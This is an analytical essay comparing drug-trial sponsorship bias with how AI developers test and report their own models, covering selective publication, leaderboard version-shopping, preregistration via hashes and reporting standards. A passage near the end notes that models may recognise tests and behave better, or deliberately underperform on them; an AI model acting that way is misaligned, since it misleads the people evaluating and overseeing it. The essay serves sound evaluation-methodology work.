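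Rerunning an old test takes little work compared with developing a new model, and the result fits on one line of a table. If the old test has become misleading, for example because its questions leaked into the training data, the developer can say so beside the score. Reporting both the old and new tests for one release doesn't prevent a developer from trying ten replacements and adopting the one on which its model does best. To rule that out, the developer would have to choose the replacement before seeing the new model's results.

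## Do developers' own tests favour their own models?

AI developers and drug companies both test their own products. Medical researchers have found that company-funded trials tend to favour the company's drug, and the usual checks on a trial's quality don't explain why. There is much less evidence about AI developers. They have the same opportunities to favour their own products, but the largest audit so far doesn't show whether their published scores are too high.

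### Company-funded drug trials

The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) of 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

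Weaker methods don't explain the difference. The two groups did about equally well on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and the industry-funded studies did better at concealing who received which treatment. But the industry-funded studies' conclusions matched their results less often. The review found only four relevant papers on harms, and the uncertainty was too large to show a difference in either direction.

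Companies may put their money into better drugs, which would be an innocent explanation for part of this pattern. Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly help test that explanation, because two drugs can't each be better than the other. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) took the abstracts of 30 such trials of newer antipsychotics, all company-funded, hid the drugs' names and doses, and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30 (90%), the abstract favoured the sponsor's drug. When different companies had tested the same two drugs, the winner tended to change with the sponsor.

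The physicians rated abstracts, not data, so the 90% partly reflects how the researchers described their results. An abstract that called two drugs about equal but stressed a minor advantage of one counted as favouring that drug.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by using the measured effects. It compares trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs, mostly antidepressants, under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. On average, sponsorship by its manufacturer raised a drug's measured advantage over the other treatments in the trial by 0.17 standard deviations, which is 49% of the average advantage of 0.35.

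Sponsorship doesn't have this effect everywhere. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?* found that the trials did not, on average, favour the sponsored drug when measured by how many patients stopped treatment for any reason. In animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies without industry funding. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

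### How a sponsor can get a favourable result

A sponsor's first chance to favour its own drug is in choosing the comparison treatment. Oostrom found that companies tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors, which is why the study compares only trials of the same pairs of drugs.

The choice of dose can also favour the sponsor's drug. By the mid-1990s, there was evidence that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses caused more side effects without working better. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, but Heres and colleagues found that competitors consistently used higher doses, in some trials up to 12 mg. In contrast, several trials limited olanzapine to 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. Heres and colleagues suggest that a sponsor could ask the rival company what dose of the rival's drug to use.

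Sponsors also decide which patients can take part. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years by the time newer drugs were tested against it, so some patients had probably already tried it without success. Researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded those patients. Including them would have put risperidone at a disadvantage.

After the trial, the sponsor can choose how to analyse and describe the data. Researchers can count only the patients who stayed in the trial, or include those who left by using their last recorded scores. Heres and colleagues cite a report that highlighted the first analysis even though the second showed no significant difference. Other reports described favourable results in detail and gave unfavourable ones a short sentence at the end. Heres and colleagues stress that most of these problems were subtle and that they saw no attempt to mislead.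 They add that only repeating each trial without the suspected flaw could prove that the flaw had changed the result.

Finally, the sponsor can leave a trial unpublished. In theory, two companies could each seem to beat the other this way without reporting a false figure. Suppose two AI models are equally good and each scores higher on 10 of 20 tests. If each developer publishes only the 10 tests its model wins, each set of published results will show the developer's own model winning every test.

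Oostrom estimates that missing trials explain most of the sponsorship effect. Companies were much more likely to publish a trial if their drug had done well. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the study's sample. Adding each known unpublished trial once reduced the effect by about 20%. Assuming that three more trials were missing for every one in the sample reduced it by about 90%. The 90% estimate assumes that the missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones, which nobody can check.

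Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained about 4% of the effect, but the margin of error runs from −38% to 45%, and few of the trials tested antipsychotics. This seems to be weak evidence against Heres and colleagues' theory about doses, and unequal doses could still matter for antipsychotics.

The effect of sponsorship was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require registration, and probably smaller among registered trials. Other rules and habits changed over the same years, so registration may explain only part of the difference. Favourable results are still common. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). These shares are probably higher than among ordinary trials, because successful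 trials are cited more.

### The same choices in AI testing

An AI developer can make a version of each of these choices. The last column of the table gives the evidence that developers have done so.

| Choice | Drug trial | AI test | Evidence about AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Use a weak rival drug | Use an old or weak rival model | Many reports copy rivals' scores instead of rerunning the models; effect on the ranking unknown |
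| Dose | Give the rival drug at a poor dose | Give the rival model less reasoning effort, fewer tools or a worse prompt | Settings change scores; no evidence of deliberate handicaps |
| Entry criteria | Enrol patients whom the rival drug has already failed | Build the test from another model's errors | OpenAI uses conversations in which earlier models made errors |
| Outcome | Emphasize the most flattering measure | Emphasize the most flattering metric | In four cards, Anthropic emphasized measures on which the new model had improved |
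| Analysis | Leave out patients who stopped treatment | Leave out abstentions or failed runs | The denominator can change the size of an improvement; no evidence that developers choose it after seeing the results |
| Publication | Leave a failed trial unpublished | Leave a test or a model version unpublished | Meta tested many private versions of a model on a public leaderboard |

Only the rows on entry criteria, outcome and publication describe things developers have done that may have benefited them, and none of these rows proves intent. OpenAI disclosed how it chose its conversations, and Anthropic also published the less flattering measures.

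The evidence on comparisons with rival models comes from *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models anyone can download). Two language models read each report, a third settled their disagreements, and a program checked that the passages they quoted appeared in the report. Only 8 of the 40 reports reran the rival models under the same conditions as the new one, and 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere.

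Copying a rival's score doesn't necessarily favour the new model. A score from the rival's own developer may be the best the rival can achieve, while one from an old leaderboard that used a poor prompt may be far too low. A reader who sees the two models side by side can't tell which kind of score was used, so copying could bias the comparison, but it doesn't prove that the comparison is biased.

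Selective publication is better documented. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on the site and withhold the scores they didn't like. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

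Testing many versions can produce a high score by luck. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 10 points, the best score would overstate the model's true performance by about 20 points.

The leaderboard's operators replied that they had tried to meet every developer's requests for tests, so they had not unfairly favoured companies that asked for more. They also said they published a score only for the version a developer released. This is a reasonable defence if most of the votes behind the score come after release, because new votes correct a lucky result, though they can't correct for a version that suits the site's voters better than it suits other users. Choosing the version people prefer is a normal part of product development, but readers need to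 know how many versions the developer tried, just as they need to know how many trials a drug company ran.

If Oostrom is right about drug trials, unpublished tests may matter more than any unfair setting a reader could spot in a system card, and nobody outside a company can count its unpublished tests.

### What the Evaluation Cards audit found

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. By June 2026, the collection covered 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of them.

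That party is usually not the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 95.5% of the models had scores only from outsiders and 1.5% only from their developers. Scores that came only from developers were most common for agents (15.1%) and rarest for safety (0.8%). The safety figure probably understates how often such scores appear in system cards, because the collection draws heavily on public leaderboards and lacks developers' internal safety tests unless somebody has added them. The 98.2% mainly shows that almost nobody repeats anyone else's test, whether the first tester is a developer or an outsider.

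When more than one organization reported the same metric, the scores often conflicted. Of 181 such groups of scores, 94 (52%) differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower conflict rate of 7.2%, calculated across all of the about 900 model-benchmark combinations with several reporters. At most 181 of these combinations can have had scores to compare, so Reuel and colleagues seem to have counted hundreds of combinations as free of conflict when there was nothing to check.

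Neither figure shows that developers exaggerate. For each group, Reuel and colleagues calculate

(highest score − lowest score) / range of the metric,

and flag the group if the result is above 0.05. If a developer reports 80% and an outsider 72%, the result is 0.08. It is also 0.08 if the developer reports 72% and the outsider 80%. The calculation shows the size of the gap and discards its direction.

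Many gaps also don't involve developers. The model-hosting company Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact, another outside organization, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their system can confuse benchmarks with similar names, and that their 5% threshold doesn't account for chance.

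### How to find the direction

The collection includes 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider. Reuel and colleagues don't report how often the developer's score was higher. If neither side tended to report higher scores, the developer's would be higher about half the time, leaving aside ties. A split at least as uneven as 110 to 70 would then occur by chance less than once in 200 times, if the cases were independent.

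Even a consistent gap in the developers' favour might not be due to bias. A developer knows which prompt and settings suit its model, just as a drug company knows the right dose of its own drug. An outsider may get less out of the model than a skilled user would, in which case the developer's score could be the more accurate measure of what the model can do.

A better test would use Oostrom's method by comparing how rival developers score the same two models. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers A and B publish these results on one benchmark.

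| | Model A | Model B | Model A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by developer A | 80 | 74 | +6 |
| Reported by developer B | 76 | 79 | −3 |

Suppose developer A reports that its model leads by 6 points, while developer B reports that its own model leads by 3. Let d be the true lead of model A, and suppose each developer's choices add s points to its own model's lead. Then d + s = 6 and d − s = −3, so d is 1.5 and s is 4.5. Developer A's choices would account for 4.5 of the 6 points it reports. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect when comparing only industry-funded trials (0.25 standard deviations) than when comparing drug pairs that also had independent trials (0.16), as would be expected if rival companies push the results in opposite directions.

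Readers would need the settings for both models to tell whether those 4.5 points come from unfair treatment of the rival or from a developer's better knowledge of its own model, but developers rarely publish these settings. Reuel and colleagues checked the 180 combinations mainly for two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, and the maximum length of a response. Developers' results included 0.0% of this information, and outsiders' results included 16.6%.

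Developers do slightly worse than outsiders in this comparison, but both figures are low. Outsiders often use testing software that can record settings automatically, which may explain the gap. Developers may also report important settings that this check doesn't cover, such as reasoning effort. Missing settings prevent anyone from repeating the test properly, which is how an inflated score would be discovered, but they aren't evidence that a score is inflated.

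The few cases where developers and outsiders have studied similar behaviour don't settle the question either. OpenAI's tests gave a more favourable picture of GPT-6 Astra's progress than Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection and UK AISI's tests of unauthorized attacks. But the tests weren't the same, and cases like these attract attention because the results conflict, so they can't show how often developers' results are too favourable.

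### Evidence against a simple bias

Developers do publish results that make their models look bad. Anthropic disclosed the rise in Claude Opus 5's hallucinations, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave answers about images that were missing. A company that cared only about appearances would have left these findings out.

Developers' disclosures of unfavourable results are good evidence against wholesale concealment but weaker evidence against sponsor bias. Drug companies also published unfavourable findings, often less prominently than favourable ones. The disclosures about Opus 5 and GPT-5.2 compare each model with the same company's older ones, so admitting a weakness conceded nothing to a competitor.

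Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam is a stronger counterexample because a competitor's model won. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company released the test on November 24, 2026, with a public leaderboard. The test asks easy questions, such as school arithmetic, many times each, and a model gets credit only if it is right every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third of about 18 models.

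The scoring rule also greatly affected how the models compared. When a model needed only one correct answer in several attempts, the top 12 all scored between 99.3% and 100%. Google DeepMind chose the stricter rule, under which a competitor's model scored highest.

This shows that a developer can publish a test that its own model loses, but not how often developers do so. Such exceptions also occur in drug trials, where 3 of the 30 abstracts that Heres and colleagues examined favoured the rival drug. A public benchmark may also give a company different incentives from a system card. Google DeepMind gains credibility as a tester if other companies accept its results, and few of them would probably accept a benchmark that always ranked Gemini first.

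### The interests of outside testers

Outside testers can be biased too. A security company such as Gray Swan can profit when its tests reveal weaknesses, but a tester that wants early access to the next model has an incentive to avoid offending the developer. Some organizations have both incentives, and it is hard to predict which would influence a particular result more.

Researchers can have similar conflicts of interest. Several Cohere researchers worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which criticized a leaderboard where Cohere's own models competed. Sanmi Koyejo, a senior researcher on Evaluation Cards, discloses support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among many other funders. These ties don't make either study wrong, and anyone can check their arguments. Evaluation Cards also found that developers document their tests worse than outsiders do, which is unfavourable to those three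 companies.

Some evidence also suggests that testers who depend on access still report bad news. SecureBio published its finding about the early configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused, and UK AISI published its unfavourable results on GPT-6 Astra, though both will presumably want access to future models. But if a tester softened or dropped a report to keep a developer's goodwill, outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

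Testers rarely give readers enough information to judge these conflicts. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025 from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various topics. The average score was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

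Only three of the 20 reports scored anything on that last topic, and all three came from developers (one from Cohere and two from Google). The seven reports by outside testers (Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI) all scored zero. The scores measure what a report discloses, not how well the testers did their work, and an organization may explain its funding elsewhere. But someone who reads only the report can't tell whether the developer paid for the test, chose the tester or could have withdrawn access. Medical journals routinely ask for similar information about a trial's funding.

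## Does the comparison with clinical trials hold?

Several researchers argue that AI testers should commit to a plan in advance, as clinical trial researchers do. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, compares AI developers' incentives with those of drug companies. The argument has five premises.

1. Developers gain from favourable results.
2. Testing a model leaves many choices open.
3. Developers who make these choices after seeing the results can bias what they report.
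4. In medicine, committing to the choices in advance limits this bias.
5. Developers could make the same commitment, and it would limit bias in AI tests too.

If these premises are all true, developers should preregister their safety tests by recording their questions, measurements and planned analysis with a time stamp before they know the results. Developers clearly gain from good results, because they sell the models they test. The premise about medicine is partly true, because registration seems to work better against unpublished trials than against switched outcomes. The other premises need a closer look.

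### How much room testers have

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to sway a later estimate. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models seemed strongly swayed by the number, unaffected by it, or swayed in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that all showed the effect and present them as proof that it was robust.

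Vaccaro is discussing behavioural experiments, in which researchers write their own prompts and scoring rules. A public benchmark leaves researchers fewer choices, because everyone uses the same questions and scoring. Many safety tests in system cards are closer to these behavioural experiments. OpenAI, for instance, selects the flagged conversations for its hallucination test and decides how to grade the answers.

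Choosing which result to report after seeing them all can inflate the reported score. In a simulation for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten versions of a model privately raised the best score by about 100 points. This supports the third premise but doesn't show how often developers select results for their system cards.

### A safety test run as a clinical trial

At least one AI safety study has already followed the medical rules closely. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks.

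The registered primary outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Hong and colleagues analyzed everyone they had assigned to a group, and counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks.

Other results looked less reassuring. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, a significant difference. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with language models, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues labelled this analysis post hoc, meaning they devised it after seeing the data.

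Because of the registration, readers know which result was the planned test and can treat the others as leads for further research. Otherwise, a developer could have presented the completion rate as the main finding, and a critic could have chosen the cell result. Most AI tests don't involve human participants and are much easier to run, so registering them should be feasible. It is harder to tell whether registration would achieve as much as other reforms.

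### Whether replication would do more

A clinical trial can take years and put patients at risk, while a tester can often repeat an AI test in an afternoon. Vaccaro cites economists who doubt that preregistration has much benefit for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. If anyone can check a result, a record of what the developer planned seems less necessary.

Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when studies are easy to run, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and publish one. Medical researchers who combine existing studies can also redo their analyses with almost no effort, and registries for their plans are now widely accepted.

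Repeating a test doesn't always expose this kind of selection. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings of a prompt, finds error rates between 8% and 14%, and publishes the 8%. If the low rate was luck, a rerun will probably reveal it. But if the model really does make fewer errors with that wording, an outsider who uses it will also get about 8%, and won't learn that the other 19 wordings gave higher rates. Publishing the code doesn't solve this either, because the code usually covers only the version the developer chose.

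Outsiders also seldom repeat tests, as Reuel and colleagues found, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun a test built from private ChatGPT conversations.

Replication is still the better check when the test is public, because it can reveal a misconfigured test or a false score, which a registered plan can't. An outsider can also try wordings the developer didn't use. Registration is most useful for private tests, where readers have no other way to find out whether the developer changed the measure after seeing the results.

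### Exploratory and confirmatory testing

Much safety testing is exploratory, meaning that testers look for problems they haven't predicted. Red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, change their approach as they learn, so they can't list every attack in advance. A confirmatory test, by contrast, has its question and method set in advance. Vaccaro proposes allowing both kinds of test, labeling which is which, and following up a surprising discovery with a registered test.

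The label matters more for claims about how often a model fails than for claims that it can fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that one reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, however the tester found it. But if a red teamer finds a working jailbreak on the 300th improvised attempt, "one in 300" isn't a useful failure rate, because the attacks kept changing. To get a rate, the tester could write down the successful method, choose new requests and count how often the method works on them.

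Another objection is that models change until their release and sometimes afterwards. A drug company settles on a formula before its main trial, but an AI developer may still be training a model while testing it. Testers may also use different versions of a model under the same name. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, UK AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview a month after testing the first. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before.

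Developers can deal with this by registering a plan for each release. The plan can specify the tests and which version of the model counts, such as the one customers receive on launch day, without describing the finished model. If early results will determine a later step, the plan can include the rule for that decision. Vaccaro gives the example of switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot test exceeds 90%.

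Plans also need to change when testers discover mistakes. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, includes a dated amendment to its plan. The researchers had found a flaw in a measurement when using it on earlier data, and they changed the plan before reading any answers or scores from the new test. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) is stricter. Under its rules, researchers must log every departure from the plan with a reason, and any unreported departure invalidates the test.

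Registering a test for each release doesn't stop a developer from running it on every draft of a model and training until the score is good. The developer has then followed the plan, but the score no longer predicts how the model will do on new questions. The developer also needs to hold back some questions until the model is final.

### How a hash commits a developer to a private plan

Publishing a full plan could spoil the test, because questions that appear online may end up in a model's training data. A developer can avoid this by instead publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan's file.

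1. The developer writes the plan, including the questions, settings, grader, primary outcome and number of runs, and adds a long random string.
2. It puts the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, while changing even a comma gives a completely different one.
3. It publishes the code through an independent service that records the date, but keeps the file private.
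4. It runs the tests.
5. It publishes the file with the results, or gives it to an auditor if the questions must stay secret. Anyone with the file can calculate the code and compare it with the published one.

If the codes match, the file existed by the recorded date and hasn't changed since. This works because nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 code or to make two different files with the same code. Without the random string, someone who knew the rest of the plan could find the pass mark by calculating the code for each possible mark and seeing which one matches.

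Researchers already use this method for AI tests. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) publishes hashes of its plans and explains how to check them. Anthropic uses hashes on a larger scale for a different purpose. When Claude finds a security flaw in someone else's software, Anthropic publishes a hash of the details, then reveals the details once the time allowed for a fix has passed. Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes by November 2. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash from the list, even if it withdraws the finding.

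The list also shows why someone other than the developer should supply the date. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the date it calculated the code. This hardly matters for a list of software flaws, but it would for a test plan, because the purpose of dating a plan is to prove when it was written.

Even with an independent date, a hash can't prove that the developer wrote the plan before seeing the results. The developer might have run the tests privately, written a plan to suit the results and then published the hash. *Instrument Effects* reduced this uncertainty by starting one run 18 seconds after saving the rules for it, and recording in the output which version it used. That ties the run to the plan, but it can't rule out an earlier, unrecorded run.

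A hash also cannot prove that the developer filed only one plan. The developer could file ten plans, each with a different primary outcome, and reveal only the one with the best result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) notes that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate plans and that another, OSF, eventually makes every plan public. A list like Anthropic's would also help, because readers could see how many plans the developer had not revealed.

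*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes rules for auditing AI systems that do research, adds a statistical safeguard. Testers divide a fixed total risk of error among their audits in advance, and every audit they start uses up its share even if they never finish it. If they split a 5% risk equally among ten audits, each audit would have to meet a 0.5% standard. Filing more plans would therefore make each audit harder to pass. But the safeguard works only if the developer registers every attempt.

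### Registering a study for the next model

Thomas and Gligorić, of Johns Hopkins University, and Shah, of Carnegie Mellon, propose a way to stop researchers from trying out a study before they register it. Researchers would register the full method and a rule for choosing a future model, and run the study on the first model released afterwards that fits the rule. Since they had no access to that model when they registered, they can't have adjusted the method to get the result they wanted from it.

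Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on research that uses language models to label data, not on safety tests. In one task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the right answer was presumably always "a person". In the other task, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

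The researchers ran both tasks with 11 configurations, which varied the prompt's wording, the randomness of the output and whether the model judged items one at a time or in batches. They tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released. The third and fourth rows below are counts from their published results, excluding cases without valid answers.

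| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Later day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Counted as a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Model-configuration pairs with a false finding | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Models with at least one false finding | 12 of 19 (63%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| False findings that the next model did not repeat | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |

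A dishonest researcher who could search all 11 configurations would have found a false result on 63% of the models in the first task and 83% in the second. If the researcher had to commit to a configuration that worked on the current model, they would have found a false result on the next model about 26% or 27% of the time, less than half as often.

These figures are weaker evidence that tricks for one model fail on the next. Most configurations produced no false finding on a typical model, so many would have produced none on the next model anyway. For the peer reviews, a configuration that had just produced a false finding was about twice as likely as an average one to produce another (26% against 12%). For the food diaries, the two rates were almost the same (27% against 24%). Many of the diary findings were probably due to luck, since a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about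 31% of the time. Registration should block lucky results too, so this doesn't count against the proposal. Thomas and colleagues also found high blocking rates with other thresholds, except very low ones.

The researchers followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had produced false findings on the previous model, six failed to do so on Grok. In the full data, at least 60% of false findings still disappeared when the researchers assumed that a cheat would choose the most promising configuration. Real effects in the diary task were about as easy to detect on the next model as on the same one. The median wait for a new model was only about ten days.

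Outside testers could use this method for safety tests right away. A company such as Artificial Analysis could register its questions and grader before OpenAI releases its next model. The method is less convincing when OpenAI uses it, because OpenAI has access to the model long before the public does. A developer would have to register before training started, and outsiders would have to trust its account of when training started.

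### What registration leaves unsolved

Researchers who build predictive models, such as programs that estimate which teenagers are depressed, have debated registration for several years. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part form. Before training, researchers state the question, the data, the measure of success and any comparison models. Before the final test, they describe the finished model, list any changes and say whether they have already used the test data.

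Six doctoral students tried the form, and five saw benefits. But when Hofman and colleagues asked what the students would do if the final score was disappointing, three described steps that would reuse the test data. Unless they reported this fully, their next score would be misleading. The study is tiny, but these students had just heard why researchers should use test data only once, so a form apparently can't replace an understanding of its purpose.

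One student also pointed out that researchers could depart from their plan without anyone noticing. Jessica Hullman, who helped design the form, concedes in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that registration is "still an honor system" and warns readers not to treat it as a stamp of good science. Hofman and colleagues expect registration to matter less where new data keep arriving, because everyday use will eventually expose an inflated score. Everyday use may expose a chatbot's obvious mistakes, but not rare failures or plausible errors that users miss.

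Registration can't improve a bad measure either. Kaur's analysis of rare harms is a good example. Suppose a model's rate of harmful responses is either h or a lower rate l. If a test of n prompts produces no harmful response, the odds that the true rate is h are multiplied by

((1 − h) / (1 − l))^n.

The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model's failure rate seems equally likely to be 1% or 0.5% before a test of that size, a result with no failures lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to about 44%, so the test provides almost no evidence. At those rates, a tester would need about 4,600 responses without a failure to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. Registering the 520-prompt test would not change this, but a plan that had to justify its sample size, as trial protocols do, would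 reveal the problem before anyone ran the test.

Another difference from drug trials is that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Kaur notes that models can also deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Keeping the questions private makes recognition less likely, but a model may still notice that a situation is artificial. Testers can at least plan to report how often a model mentions being tested.

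In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz (2026) objects that registration changes neither researchers' incentives nor the fragility of their results. Both objections apply to AI. Vaccaro partly answers the one about fragility by suggesting that testers could register a range of prompts and models, along with a rule for combining the results, and report every result. This would show readers how much the result depends on the wording, but it wouldn't change the incentives.

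This makes enforcement the weakest part of the comparison. Drug researchers answer to ethics committees, regulators and journals, although COMPare found that journals often published trials with switched outcomes. A developer can publish a system card without satisfying any comparable body. A hash makes a broken commitment easier to prove, but someone still has to require the commitment and compare it with the report.

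### Which parts survive

The comparison with clinical trials holds well for the problem but less well for the solution. AI developers have the same reasons as drug companies to prefer good results, and at least as much freedom to select them. They can also commit to a test plan with little effort and without revealing their questions. A developer that claims its new model hallucinates less than the old one on a private test, or that a failure rate is below some limit, has no good reason not to choose the measure, the grader and the comparison in advance.

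The comparison doesn't justify registering every test. Red teamers should remain free to improvise, and for public benchmarks, independent reruns are usually more useful than a registered plan. Medical researchers can't later take a measurement that a trial missed, but AI testers can save every response and grade it again under a different definition. If developers published these responses where privacy and safety allow, readers would have less need to trust the developers' choice of measure. A public list of planned tests would still be useful, because the responses would not reveal the tests that developers left out.

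A voluntary registry for AI tests would probably achieve less than trial registration has, because developers with something to hide could stay out of it. Its results would probably be modest until customers, governments or outside auditors insist on registration, but that is no reason for developers to wait.

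## Reporting rules for system cards

Several groups have written rules for reporting AI tests, and some borrowed directly from medicine. The rules differ in who they are for, when they apply and how much they require. Most are voluntary, and the most detailed set covers only tests related to chemical and biological weapons.

### Existing proposals

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) settled on its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organizations. For each test, a developer should give the number of questions, an example with its answer, the grader, the exact version of the model, the safeguards in use, the margin of error and a comparison such as human experts' scores. These details must be in the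 report itself, so that readers don't have to search other papers for them.

McCaslin and colleagues name CONSORT as one of the precedents for their standard, and one of their criteria resembles the rule about primary outcomes. Under this criterion, developers should state which score would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose that score before or after the test. In an invented example, the developer registers a threshold of 60%, the score of an undergraduate science student. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that it has the ability and would require further tests.

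*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to score reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard, so the scores show what developers did without it. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied fully or partly, but no single test met more than 11. Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. For a virology test, Google gave margins of error but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. None of the three included an example question.

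OpenAI's results on that virology test show how much the question format can matter. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct choice, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. In the version that the test's makers recommended after OpenAI's report came out, a model has to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only the report could conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, and so underestimate the newer model's risk.

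PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues, starts before the test is run. Evaluators set goals, design the test, and write and register a plan. They later report every departure from the plan and the reason for it. Carro and colleagues took the idea partly from drug trials. They object that a form completed only after the test can "wash questionable practices". They also note that recent system cards contain little about why the developer chose its tests, whether it ran others, or whether the questions overlapped with the training data.

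Reuel and colleagues used 730 recommendations from 52 papers to design Evaluation Cards, a five-part record that covers a test from design to publication. Software fills in much of the record from published sources, because evaluators have rarely adopted forms that they must complete by hand. No field is compulsory. Each score has a path that identifies what was measured. For example, the path for a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" shows that it is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. This makes results much easier to compare, but the software can collect only published information, so it can mark a missing setting but can't find a test that the developer kept private.

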